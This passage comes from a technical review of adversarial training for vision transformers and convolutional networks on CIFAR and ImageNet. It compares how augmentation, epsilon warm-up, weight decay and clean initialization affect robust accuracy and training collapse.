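In their augmentation experiments, CutMix, MixUp and the two together each made ViT-B more robust on CIFAR-10, while RandAugment made it less robust. Swin-B behaved similarly on Imagenette. Mo and colleagues concluded that RandAugment was too difficult for transformers in adversarial training, and used CutMix and MixUp by default from then on. Comparing their earlier and later results gives an idea of the gain under AutoAttack:

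| Network and dataset | Crops and flips | With CutMix and MixUp |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 48.33% | 49.06% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 45.28% | 46.89% |
| ViT-B, Imagenette | 64.20% | 67.00% |
| Swin-B, Imagenette | 74.00% | 74.60% |

The gains are small. All the Imagenette accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 images and a standard error of about 2 points, so those two rows are weak evidence on their own.

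Ordinary pre-training mattered much more. Starting from random weights, ViT-B reached only about 30% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images. The network was underfitting, so it had little to gain from a method that prevents memorization. Starting from ImageNet weights raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. The benefit Mo and colleagues found from augmentation was therefore in networks that had first learned to fit the data.

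### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, offered a way to reconcile these results by separating two properties of an augmentation. They define its hardness with the help of a network M that has gone through adversarial training without augmentation:

$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on augmented test images}}$$

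For example, if a network's robust accuracy is 50% on ordinary test images and 40% on rotated ones, the rotation has a hardness of 1.25. Diversity is the variety of changes made to the training images, which can increase while the average hardness stays the same.

Li and Spratling trained networks with 12 distortions, most of them at seven levels of hardness. Greater hardness generally reduced robust overfitting, but its effect on accuracy had three stages. A few mild distortions raised both clean and robust accuracy. As hardness increased, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy still improved. Beyond a certain point, which depended strongly on the network's capacity, both fell even though overfitting continued to shrink.

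Researchers tested the effect of diversity by giving each image one distortion from a pool of up to ten, all about equally hard. Larger pools reduced overfitting and raised both clean and robust accuracy. The total amount of augmentation is therefore a poor guide to its value. RandAugment adds diversity, which should help, but it can also make images too hard for the network.

Their own scheme combines flips, Random Erasing, several color and shape distortions, and a new crop that cuts out a region of random shape and moves it to a random place in the frame. This crop gives more variety than pad and crop. Without averaging, the scheme made the final network clearly more robust than the early-stopped baseline, which scored 48.21% under AutoAttack. In a later comparison, *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023), the scheme reached 50.66% at the best checkpoint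 and 50.00% at the end, so hardly any overfitting remained.

Other researchers had reported that AutoAugment, a predecessor of RandAugment with a learned set of distortions, greatly improved robustness. Li and Spratling also found that a model trained with AutoAugment scored 48.71% under AutoAttack, only half a point above the baseline. Training with AutoAugment had made PGD less effective at finding errors, so most of the reported gain was an artifact of testing with PGD.

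Augmentation alone seems to help more when images are scarce. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) used a reduced CIFAR-10 in which some classes have many images and others very few. All seven augmentations they tried, including MixUp, CutMix and RandAugment, beat the best checkpoint of the baseline. This comparison comes from learning curves measured with PGD, which can give misleading results with AutoAugment, so the size of each gain is uncertain. When they restricted RandAugment to a single distortion, only Contrast improved on the baseline, which again suggests that the gains come from diversity.

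### Explanations of robust overfitting

One explanation is that robust classification requires more data than ordinary classification. *Does Order Matter* (2026), a study of robust generalization, notes that it can require far more labeled examples even in simple mathematical models. With too few examples, a network can learn to resist attacks on its training images in ways that do not carry over to other images.

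Memorizing noise in the training images may reduce a network's robustness. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last. At the last checkpoint, the network still classified them correctly without an attack. The proposed explanation is that it had kept the useful features but had also memorized noise, which moved its decision boundary closer to these test images. This would explain the rising clean accuracy that Rice and colleagues observed.

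Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) proposed a more specific mechanism in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. Some features belong to several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network distinguish a car from a bird, but they also raise its output for "truck", which adds to the loss when the label is only "car". Early in training, the benefit outweighs this added loss. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only cars have, but it then stops using evidence that would have helped against attacks on new images.

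To measure this, Wei and colleagues recorded how much each feature in the network's last layer contributed to the output for the correct class. Averaging over attacked test images gave a vector A for each class, and they compared the vectors of every two classes by their cosine similarity:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\qquad \mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max(C_{ij},0)$$

A high class attribution similarity (CAS) means that the network uses many shared features. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CAS fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, on Tiny ImageNet and in a small DeiT.

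At a radius of 2/255, Wei and colleagues found little robust overfitting and no significant change in shared features between the best and last checkpoints. Both the overfitting and the change in shared features grew as the radius increased to 8/255. At larger radii, the late decline shrank from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 at 16/255, apparently because the network learned fewer shared features to begin with. They also proved that, in a simplified model with three classes, training drops the shared features altogether once the radius exceeds a threshold.

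They also proved that label smoothing raises this threshold. A softened label leaves some probability for other classes, so training pushes the network less strongly to discard features that the correct class shares with them. The same reasoning might apply to the mixed labels of MixUp and CutMix, although these divide the probability between the classes of two randomly chosen images rather than between similar classes.

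In the experiments, shared features decline along with robustness, but this does not prove that the decline causes the overfitting. A network might also lose shared features as a side effect of memorizing individual images. Both explanations could be true, and in either case more varied training data should help.

### What CIFAR suggests about ImageNet

ImageNet-1k has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and the usual perturbation radius is half as large. If both differences reduce robust overfitting, underfitting should be a bigger problem than overfitting on ImageNet, and heavy augmentation could do more harm than good. None of the CIFAR experiments tested this hypothesis directly.

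The best support comes from CIFAR runs in which Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside images, which eliminated robust overfitting. With this extra data, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of the 36-million-parameter network from 63.05% to 62.06%, but raised that of the 267-million-parameter network from 65.88% to 66.56%. They attributed the drop to the smaller network's limited capacity. CutMix therefore no longer helped in general, and its smaller remaining benefit depended on network size.

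Plentiful data also made long training worthwhile. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on CIFAR-10 and 50 million images from a generative model. They used weight averaging and label smoothing, and tested the last checkpoint without early stopping. ViT-B improved from 71.31% after 2,000 epochs to 72.52% after 6,000, and ViT-L from 72.17% after 2,000 to 74.97% after 10,000.

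These epoch counts are less extreme than they look. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as is common in such work, a 2,000-epoch run uses each generated image fewer than two times on average. A 300-epoch ImageNet run uses every photograph 300 times, though with different crops and distortions. This repetition is similar to that in the 200-epoch CIFAR runs that overfit.

The comparison of dataset sizes has a similar weakness. ImageNet has more images in total but only about 1,280 per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Each image also has 49 times as many values for the attacker to change, and *Does Order Matter* reviews theoretical results suggesting that the need for data grows with the number of input values. Perturbations of radius 4/255 may therefore be harder to defend against on ImageNet than on CIFAR.

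Rice and colleagues' ImageNet experiment also counts against the hypothesis. They continued adversarially training a public ResNet-50 at 4/255, and its accuracy against PGD fell from 37.3% at the best checkpoint to an average of 14.5% over the last five epochs.

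## Why training collapses when heavy augmentation and attacks start together

Some adversarial training runs with heavy augmentation collapse before overfitting can matter, ending with almost no robustness or almost no accuracy at all. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports such a collapse on ImageNet, during an attempt to compare a transformer and a convolutional network on equal terms.

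### DeiT-S and augmentation warm-up

DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are similar in size and reached almost the same clean accuracy with ordinary training (76.8% and 76.9%). Bai and colleagues trained both for 100 epochs against a one-step attack at 4/255, using the usual recipe for each type of network. ResNet-50 was trained with SGD and no regularization except weight decay, while DeiT-S was trained with AdamW, which adjusts the update size for each weight separately, along with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. They dropped Random Erasing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation from the DeiT-S recipe to avoid over-regularizing such a short run.

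ResNet-50 trained successfully, but DeiT-S ended with about 4% robust accuracy against five-step PGD. Bai and colleagues blamed over-regularization: they thought images that were both heavily augmented and attacked were too hard for DeiT-S to learn. They therefore used augmentation warm-up, gradually strengthening the augmentation over the first ten epochs. For example, they raised RandAugment's magnitude from 1 to 9. With warm-up, DeiT-S reached about 44% robust accuracy against the same attack, 35.5% against AutoAttack, and 66.5% on clean images.

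After the warm-up, DeiT-S trained for the remaining 90 epochs on images as hard as those in the collapsed run, and it learned from them. This suggests that the images were too hard for a network with random weights, but not for DeiT-S in general.

Bai and colleagues also trained DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe, which has no heavy augmentation. Training was stable, but clean accuracy was only 59.9%, and robust accuracy against 100-step PGD was 31.9%, compared with 40.3% for the warm-up run. They attributed the low accuracy to overfitting, which transformers are prone to without strong augmentation, and to SGD, which suits transformers poorly because the gradients in their attention layers are very uneven. But they changed the optimizer, learning-rate schedule and augmentation all at once, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Debenedetti and colleagues later trained DeiT-S with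 AdamW, light augmentation and a larger weight decay, and got 66.8% clean and 37.9% robust accuracy. Much of the loss in the earlier test therefore probably came from the optimizer or its schedule rather than from the missing augmentation.

In the reverse test, ResNet-50 became very unstable with heavy augmentation and sometimes collapsed. It also collapsed with AdamW. Only the transformer's activation function helped. Replacing ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth GELU raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 26.4% to 35.5% without heavy augmentation, matching DeiT-S.

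### Collapses in other networks

Training failed more completely for ConvNeXt-T, which reached 0.08% in both clean and robust accuracy when Debenedetti and colleagues used the canonical recipe. It also failed when they increased the perturbation radius gradually (ε warm-up). Singh and colleagues also report failing to train a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation.

Training can also collapse without heavy augmentation. PoolFormer-M12, a transformer-like network that uses simple averaging instead of attention, trained successfully with the canonical recipe but collapsed with light augmentation when the weight decay was 0.5. Mo and colleagues saw collapses on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette in networks with ordinary ImageNet pretraining. The table lists the reported cases. Mo and colleagues used a radius of 8/255, and their accuracies in the last column are for CIFAR-10.

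| Network | Conditions | Outcome | What worked instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S (Bai and colleagues) | Random weights, heavy augmentation | About 4% against five-step PGD | Augmentation warm-up: about 44% |
| ResNet-50 (Bai and colleagues) | Heavy augmentation, or AdamW | Unstable or collapsed | SGD without heavy augmentation |
| ConvNeXt-T (Debenedetti and colleagues) | Random weights, canonical recipe | 0.08% | Light augmentation, ε warm-up and higher weight decay: 44.4% |
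| ConvNeXt (Singh and colleagues) | Random weights, heavy augmentation | Failed | Clean initialization: 46.5% for ConvNeXt-T |
| XCiT-S12 (Debenedetti and colleagues) | Canonical recipe at 8/255 | Failed | ε warm-up |
| PoolFormer-M12 (Debenedetti and colleagues) | Light augmentation, weight decay 0.5 | Collapsed | Weight decay 0.05: 34.7% |
| ViT-B and DeiT-S (Mo and colleagues) | Clean initialization, crops and flips | 10%, the level of chance | Limiting the size of the gradient: 48.3% and 47.3% |
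| Swin-B (Mo and colleagues) | Clean initialization, CutMix and MixUp, AdamW with sudden learning-rate drops | 10% | AdamW with a cyclic learning rate: 45.2% |

These cases differ in network, optimizer and augmentation, and several of the remedies don't involve augmentation. Heavy augmentation seems to be one of several things that can make training collapse when the start is already difficult.

### Gradients that are too small or too large

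The attack alone can keep a network from learning anything. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, showed this first for linear classifiers. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and a weight vector w, the average loss under the worst perturbation is

$$L_\epsilon(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\right)\right]$$

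where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The term y w·x is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from it. Starting from zero, moving the weights in some direction lowers the loss only if the average margin in that direction exceeds ε‖w‖₁. If ε is so large that no direction meets this condition, the best choice is w = 0, a classifier that gives every image the same answer. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues proved the corresponding result for three or more classes.

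The proof does not carry over to deep networks, but they also start with small weights and behaved similarly in experiments. During the first 2,000 updates of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a larger radius led to smaller gradients, the weights stayed closer to their starting values, and the error on attacked training images fell more slowly. Some runs ended with a constant classifier. In ReLU networks, this can happen when every unit in a layer outputs zero for all training images, which blocks the gradient to earlier layers.

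The failed ConvNeXt-T looks like a constant classifier too. Its accuracy of 0.08% is 4 correct images out of 5,000, and giving the same answer every time would get about 5 right. The attack also did not change the accuracy, as expected if the output did not depend on the image. Heavy augmentation could contribute to such a failure by making the class harder to recognize, leaving an untrained network with a smaller margin for the attack to cancel. This is an extrapolation, since Liu, Salzmann and colleagues varied the radius and not the augmentation.

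Mo and colleagues observed the opposite problem in their ViT runs, where the gradient exploded at the start of training. They fixed this with gradient clipping, which shrinks the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, here 1. Clipping made almost no difference to convolutional networks. Swin-B trained without it, but its robust accuracy was 0.4 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1 point lower on Imagenette.

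It is unclear which of the two problems caused DeiT-S training to fail on ImageNet. This matters because gradient clipping limits gradients that are too large but doesn't help when they are already too small.

### Learning-rate warm-up

Debenedetti and colleagues showed that DeiT-S can train without collapsing when heavy augmentation starts in the first epoch. They trained it from random weights with the canonical recipe, without augmentation warm-up or ε warm-up, and reached 66.3% clean and 32.7% robust accuracy. Their augmentation also included Random Erasing, which Bai and colleagues had left out.

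They suspected that learning-rate warm-up made the difference. Warm-up raises the learning rate from near zero to its peak over the first epochs, so that the unreliable gradients of an untrained network cannot move the weights far. Their warm-up raised the rate from 0.000005 to 0.0005 over ten epochs, and they report that the earlier work used five. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing two separate implementations, which may have differed in other ways.

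Mo and colleagues' experiments with Swin-B offer some support for this explanation. Training with AdamW collapsed when the schedule began at the full learning rate, but worked with a cyclic schedule, which normally begins low. Singh and colleagues also note that the 300 epochs for which Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained a ViT-B with heavy augmentation allow a gentler warm-up. In Singh and colleagues' own runs, the learning rate peaked at epoch 10 when training lasted 50 epochs and at epoch 20 when it lasted 250 or 300.

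However, a longer warm-up is not always enough. The ConvNeXt-T that ended at 0.08% had the same ten-epoch warm-up as the successful DeiT-S. On MNIST, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found that ε warm-up made training work across a wider range of learning rates, while learning-rate warm-up did not have a similar benefit.

### Clean initialization

Singh and colleagues avoided the difficult start by initializing adversarial training with a network already trained on ImageNet-1k without attacks. Such a network has almost no robustness at first, but its loss on clean images is low, which they say helps considerably in the early stages. This let them use heavy augmentation from the first epoch, even for small networks and in runs of only 50 epochs.

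Clean initialization and augmentation warm-up both introduce heavy augmentation and attacks one after the other. Augmentation warm-up uses the attack from the start and adds augmentation gradually. Clean initialization reverses the order, because nearly all the networks that Singh and colleagues started from had already been through ordinary training with heavy augmentation, which included distorted and blended images. Only the attack was new to these networks when adversarial training began.

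*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reported an earlier case in which changing the starting weights helped. Training from random weights at a large radius could not reduce the loss sufficiently, even on the training images. Training at the same radius succeeded when it started from a network already trained at a smaller one. The network could therefore fit the attacked images, but training from random weights failed to find weights that did so.

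Clean initialization also improves networks that would not have collapsed. The table shows its effect when random cropping was the only augmentation during adversarial training. All runs lasted 50 epochs and used a two-step attack.

| Network | Robust accuracy, random weights | Robust accuracy, clean initialization | Gain | Gain in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | +4.5 | +5.4 |
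| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 37.6% | 42.2% | +4.6 | +4.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | +7.2 | +7.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | 33.5% | 41.8% | +8.3 | +7.4 |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | +7.3 | +5.3 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 34.4% | 44.3% | +9.9 | +8.4 |

The isotropic networks gained most. Singh and colleagues describe these networks as harder to train. Attention is not the reason, because the isotropic ConvNeXt is one of them and does not use attention.

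Part of the gain may come from the additional ordinary training. The networks with random weights had 50 epochs, which is short for a transformer. Singh and colleagues did not train them for longer, so the table cannot show how much of the gap would close with more epochs. The "basic augmentation" also describes only the adversarial phase, so some of the benefit could come from the heavy augmentation in the ordinary training before it.

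Better ordinary training beforehand did not help further. Singh and colleagues tried weights from networks trained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k, this time with heavy augmentation in the adversarial phase. Compared with ImageNet-1k weights, these changed robust accuracy by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs, −0.3 after 300 epochs, and −0.4 for ViT-B after 50 epochs. Mo and colleagues had also found no benefit on CIFAR-10, where ImageNet-21k weights were slightly worse than ImageNet-1k weights. It seems to be enough for the network to classify the images reasonably well before adversarial training starts.

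A short phase of ordinary training may bring some of the same benefit. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) split a fixed number of epochs into an ordinary phase followed by an adversarial one. Across several datasets and architectures, they report similar or better robustness, higher clean accuracy and 8–25% less training computation, because ordinary epochs need no attack steps. They suggest that the first phase gives the network useful features and avoids the instability caused by training on strong attacks from the start.

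### A failed start and a poor final result

A run can start well and still end with poor robustness. The clearest case is XCiT-S12 trained with the canonical recipe. It learned to classify images, with a clean accuracy of 71.7%, close to the 72.3% it later reached with the light recipe, but its robust accuracy was only 28.7%. Making the start of training easier with ε warm-up added only 0.66 points.

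When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with heavy augmentation, training failed at the start, and augmentation warm-up fixed that. When Debenedetti and colleagues did the same, training started properly but ended at 32.7%. This was below the 35.5% of the warm-up run and the 37.9% that Debenedetti and colleagues got with light augmentation and higher weight decay, so preventing the collapse did not make heavy augmentation the best choice for this network. Similarly, after clean initialization, heavy augmentation clearly helped ConvNeXt-T but made almost no difference to ViT-S in 50 epochs.

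Collapsed runs are therefore poor evidence about the value of heavy augmentation. The gap between 0.08% and 44.4% for ConvNeXt-T shows that the canonical recipe can stop this network from learning at all, but not how robust the network would be if it got through early training. However, collapse cannot explain why removing heavy augmentation helped XCiT-S12, because that network was already training successfully.

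## The light recipe for vision transformers

With the canonical recipe, XCiT-S12 reached a robust accuracy of only 28.70%, compared with the 35.51% that Bai and colleagues got from a GELU ResNet-50 without heavy augmentation. In ordinary training, XCiT-S12 has the higher clean accuracy, at 82.0% against 76.0%. Debenedetti and colleagues suspected that the recipe, rather than the architecture, was limiting the transformer's robustness, and searched for a better recipe.

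### The procedure

The light recipe replaces the canonical recipe's heavy augmentation with light augmentation, adds ε warm-up and raises the weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5.

1. Give the network random starting weights.
2. Cut a random region out of each training image, covering between 8% and 100% of its area. Resize the region to 224 by 224 pixels, flip it horizontally at random and jitter its colors.
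3. Add random noise within the current radius and take one FGSM step to raise the loss.
4. Update the weights with AdamW at a weight decay of 0.5.
5. Continue for 110 epochs. Over the first ten, raise the radius from 0 to 4/255 and the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0005. Then keep the radius fixed and lower the learning rate along a cosine curve to 0.00005.

The radius after t epochs is therefore

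$$\epsilon(t)=\frac{4}{255}\cdot\min\left(\frac{t}{10},\,1\right)$$

so halfway through the warm-up the attacker can change each color value by only 2.

The learning rate is for batches of 512 images and rises in proportion to batch size for larger batches. Most runs used a single attack step, but the largest XCiT and the XCiT models trained at 8/255 needed two. The remaining settings follow DeiT, apart from repeated augmentation. DeiT uses label smoothing of 0.1, so the light recipe probably does too.

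The recipe is light only in a relative sense, since a crop that keeps 8% of a photograph can remove most of the object. When Debenedetti and colleagues later fine-tuned their networks on the small images of CIFAR, they dropped color jitter and made the crops much milder because they expected the networks to underfit otherwise.

### The search on 100 classes

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 models on the 100-class subset and measured robust accuracy with APGD-CE. Repeating the search on all of ImageNet-1k with XCiT-S12 would have taken 2,632 hours on TPUv3 hardware. They chose the architecture, ε warm-up, augmentation and weight decay in that order, fixing each before moving to the next, so they tuned the weight decay only for light augmentation.

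They compared architectures under heavy augmentation, and XCiT-S12 reached 54.80% robust accuracy, compared with 33.32% for DeiT-S and 35.84% for CaiT-S-12, two other transformers of similar size. To save computation, they ran the rest of the search on XCiT-N12, which has only 3 million parameters. It reached 48.46% clean and 30.48% robust accuracy, while XCiT-S12 reached 85.06% clean accuracy on the same classes. The search therefore used a network that had trouble learning the task, which probably favored any change that made training easier.

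The ε warm-up was one such change. XCiT-N12 had trained without it, but had made little progress in the first few epochs.

| Length of ε warm-up | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (APGD-CE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.46% | 30.48% |
| 5 epochs | 52.04% | 32.86% |
| 10 epochs | 54.62% | 33.84% |
| 20 epochs | 56.10% | 34.88% |
| 30 epochs | 56.12% | 34.54% |

The improvement leveled off at 20 epochs, by which point clean accuracy had risen by 7.6 points and robust accuracy by 4.4. Debenedetti and colleagues chose ten epochs for the full dataset, reasoning that the network would see enough easy examples because each epoch had ten times as many images.

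### All sixteen combinations of augmentations

The next experiments tested every combination of MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing on top of light augmentation. Each cell below gives robust accuracy (APGD-CE), with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| | Neither RandAugment nor Erasing | Random Erasing | RandAugment | RandAugment and Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither MixUp nor CutMix | 39.22% (66.78%) | 39.22% (67.28%) | 37.64% (65.34%) | 37.62% (64.76%) |
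| MixUp | 38.56% (61.04%) | 38.26% (60.46%) | 36.74% (57.16%) | 35.70% (55.64%) |
| CutMix | 36.30% (61.62%) | 35.74% (61.70%) | 32.92% (56.64%) | 32.40% (55.64%) |
| MixUp and CutMix | 38.18% (62.04%) | 37.20% (59.80%) | 36.06% (57.60%) | 35.38% (55.96%) |

Using none of the four gave 3.84 points more robust accuracy and about 10 points more clean accuracy than using all of them. Debenedetti and colleagues give two values for clean accuracy with all four, 56.64% in their main results and 55.96% in the full list. The higher value is probably a copying error, because it also appears in the next row of the full list, for CutMix with RandAugment.

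The full grid allows a separate estimate of each method's effect, by comparing the eight runs that used the method with the eight that did not. On average, CutMix and RandAugment each lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 points and Random Erasing lowered it by 0.5, while MixUp raised it by 0.6. All four lowered clean accuracy, Random Erasing by 0.9 points and the other three by 3.4 to 4.0.

The average for MixUp is misleading because its effect depended on CutMix. Adding MixUp lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 points on average without CutMix but raised it by 2.4 points with CutMix. The likely reason is that Debenedetti and colleagues built their code on timm, a widely used library of image models, which by default applies only one of the two methods to each batch when a user turns on both. Adding MixUp to CutMix would then replace about half of the CutMix batches with MixUp batches. Consistent with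 this, the run with both methods lies between the runs with MixUp alone and CutMix alone in every column.

CutMix did more harm here than MixUp, the reverse of what Rebuffi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Their gain from CutMix depended on weight averaging, and their main network had 12 times as many parameters as XCiT-N12. They also found that CutMix lowered clean accuracy in small networks, which agrees with these results.

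Small differences in the grid mean little, because each combination had only one run and each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points (the 100 classes have 5,000 validation images). No heavy augmentation and Random Erasing alone are tied, and Debenedetti and colleagues chose no heavy augmentation because it was simpler. Its advantage over the full heavy mixture is much clearer, particularly in clean accuracy.

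### The steps on full ImageNet

Debenedetti and colleagues then applied the changes one at a time to XCiT-S12, using all 1,000 classes and full AutoAttack.

| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 71.68% | 28.70% | |
| With ε warm-up | 71.98% | 29.36% | +0.66 |
| With light augmentation as well | 71.70% | 38.78% | +9.42 |
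| With weight decay of 0.5 as well | 72.34% | 41.78% | +3.00 |

Removing heavy augmentation accounts for most of the 13.08-point total gain. This comparison is the strongest evidence for light augmentation because both runs used the same architecture, ε warm-up, weight decay, attack and number of epochs. Adding Random Erasing back to the finished recipe lowered robust accuracy to 40.60% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 72.42%.

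The gain from ε warm-up shrank from 4.4 points on the subset to 0.66 on the full dataset. Part of the reason may be that XCiT-S12 is much larger than XCiT-N12 and had less trouble at the start. An epoch on the full dataset also contains about ten times as many weight updates, so a slow start takes up less of the run. The gain from light augmentation grew from 3.84 to 9.42 points. This is consistent with the argument that a larger dataset needs less augmentation, but the network and the test attack changed too.

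Since each change built on the previous ones, the table cannot show how they interact. The 9.42-point gain was measured at a weight decay of 0.05, and the last 3.00-point gain was measured only after heavy augmentation had been removed. Debenedetti and colleagues suspected that the larger weight decay helped because it replaced some of the regularization from heavy augmentation. If so, the larger weight decay would help less, or even hurt, with heavy augmentation. They tested ε warm-up only with heavy augmentation, so its value in the final recipe is unknown.

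The best ImageNet model on RobustBench at the time was a WideResNet-50-2, with 38.14% robust and 68.46% clean accuracy. XCiT-S12 beat it by more than 3 points on both, with less than half the parameters. To check that AutoAttack was not failing on XCiT, Debenedetti and colleagues increased the attack radius at test time. Robust accuracy fell smoothly to about zero at 16/255, as it should if the attack works.

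### Other architectures

The same recipe also gave better results than the canonical one for three other networks, but these comparisons changed several settings at once.

| Network | What changed besides augmentation | Clean accuracy, canonical → light | Robust accuracy, canonical → light |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | ε warm-up, weight decay | 71.68% → 72.34% | 28.70% → 41.78% |
| DeiT-S | ε warm-up, weight decay | 66.30% → 66.80% | 32.70% → 37.90% |
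| PoolFormer-M12 | ε warm-up | 65.88% → 66.16% | 34.08% → 34.72% |

The remaining network, ConvNeXt-T, collapsed under the canonical recipe, so it has no meaningful baseline.

PoolFormer-M12 gives the best indication of what light augmentation does outside XCiT, because its weight decay stayed at 0.05. It gained 0.64 points, or 32 of the 5,000 test images, about as much as XCiT-S12 gained from ε warm-up alone. Light augmentation may therefore have made no difference to this network.

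The contribution of augmentation is harder to judge for DeiT-S. If ε warm-up and weight decay helped it as much as they helped XCiT-S12, they would account for 3.66 of its 5.20 points and leave about 1.5 for augmentation. This estimate is rough, since the gains may not carry over from one network to another, but it suggests that the 9.42 points for XCiT-S12 may not be typical of transformers.

Debenedetti and colleagues also trained and tested against attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 3.0, instead of the usual limit on the change to each pixel value. The light recipe raised robust accuracy from 29.38% to 39.94% for XCiT-S12, from 31.10% to 36.20% for DeiT-S and from 32.10% to 36.04% for PoolFormer-M12. The advantage of the whole recipe therefore does not depend on using the per-pixel limit.

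### Larger networks and fine-tuning

With the light recipe, XCiT-M12 reached 45.24% robust accuracy and XCiT-L12 reached 47.60%, up from 43.78% before the second attack step. These results show that the recipe works for networks of up to 104 million parameters. Debenedetti and colleagues did not train these two networks with the canonical recipe, so they don't show whether the light recipe works better than heavy augmentation at that size.

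Models trained with the light recipe were also better starting points for other datasets. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 on ImageNet at 8/255 with each recipe, then adversarially fine-tuned both versions for 20 epochs on four smaller datasets. Both versions used ε warm-up, so they differed only in augmentation and weight decay.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy at 8/255, canonical version | Robust accuracy at 8/255, light version | Gain in clean accuracy |
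|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 58.84% | 61.74% | +1.41 |
| Oxford Flowers | 42.42% | 47.91% | +6.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.37% | 56.14% | +0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.97% | 32.19% | +1.90 |

The gains were smaller than on ImageNet but consistent. After fine-tuning on Caltech-101 without any attack, the light version still had 17.12% robust accuracy, compared with 0.96% for the canonical version. Heavy augmentation therefore did not give the network robust features that transferred better to other images, at least in runs of this length.

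### The capacity explanation

After the ConvNeXt-T runs collapsed, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed that heavy augmentation uses up capacity that the network needs to resist attacks. Those collapses are poor evidence of limited capacity, because Singh and colleagues later made the same network more robust by adding heavy augmentation when they used clean initialization.

If a network is generally too small for the task, both its clean and robust accuracy should suffer. Consistent with this, removing heavy augmentation raised both for XCiT-N12 on the 100 classes. For XCiT-S12 on the full dataset, however, it raised only robust accuracy and barely changed clean accuracy.

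The difference is clearer when robust accuracy is divided by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that also withstand the attack:

| Experiment | Heavy augmentation | Light augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-N12, 100 classes (APGD-CE) | 63% | 59% |
| XCiT-S12, 1,000 classes (AutoAttack) | 41% | 54% |

With light augmentation, XCiT-N12 classified more images correctly, but a slightly smaller share of them withstood the attack, so all of its gain in robust accuracy came from better classification. XCiT-S12 classified no more images correctly than before, but many more of them withstood the attack. The search on the subset and the test on the full dataset therefore led to the same recommendation for what seem to be different reasons.

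Limited capacity is a natural explanation for the results of a network with 3 million parameters that classified only 56% of unmodified images correctly, but it fits XCiT-S12 less well. XCiT-S12 could still have enough capacity to classify heavily augmented images but not enough to also resist attacks on them. If so, its robust accuracy should be low on its training images too.

### The weak-attack explanation

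Heavy augmentation might also make the training attack less effective. Adversarial training needs perturbations close to the worst case, but a one-step attack follows the gradient only once and can miss much stronger perturbations nearby if the loss curves sharply within the allowed radius. The network then learns to classify weakly attacked images, which gives it good clean accuracy but little protection against AutoAttack. XCiT-S12 showed this pattern under the canonical recipe.

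To measure how weak the training attack was, Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss after k attack steps with the loss after a very strong attack:

$$d_k=\frac{L(\theta,x+\delta_k,y)-L(\theta,x+\delta_O,y)}{L(\theta,x+\delta_O,y)}$$

Here δₖ is the perturbation from a k-step PGD attack, and δ_O is the perturbation from a 200-step attack, which approximates the worst case. A value of 0 means the short attack raises the loss as much as the long one. If the long attack raises the loss to 2.0 and the short one only to 1.8, the value is −0.1.

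They first checked that 200 steps were enough. On a sample of images, the loss stopped rising after about 100 steps, and 20 attacks from different random starting points ended at almost the same loss. They then measured the gap for 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps on all 50,000 validation images, every ten epochs during training.

One-step attacks came closest to matching the strong attack on the two most robust networks, XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T trained with the light recipe. They were less effective on ResNet-50, and extremely ineffective on the XCiT-S12 trained with the canonical recipe and ε warm-up. These differences lasted throughout training, so the network trained with the canonical recipe learned from comparatively weak attacks.

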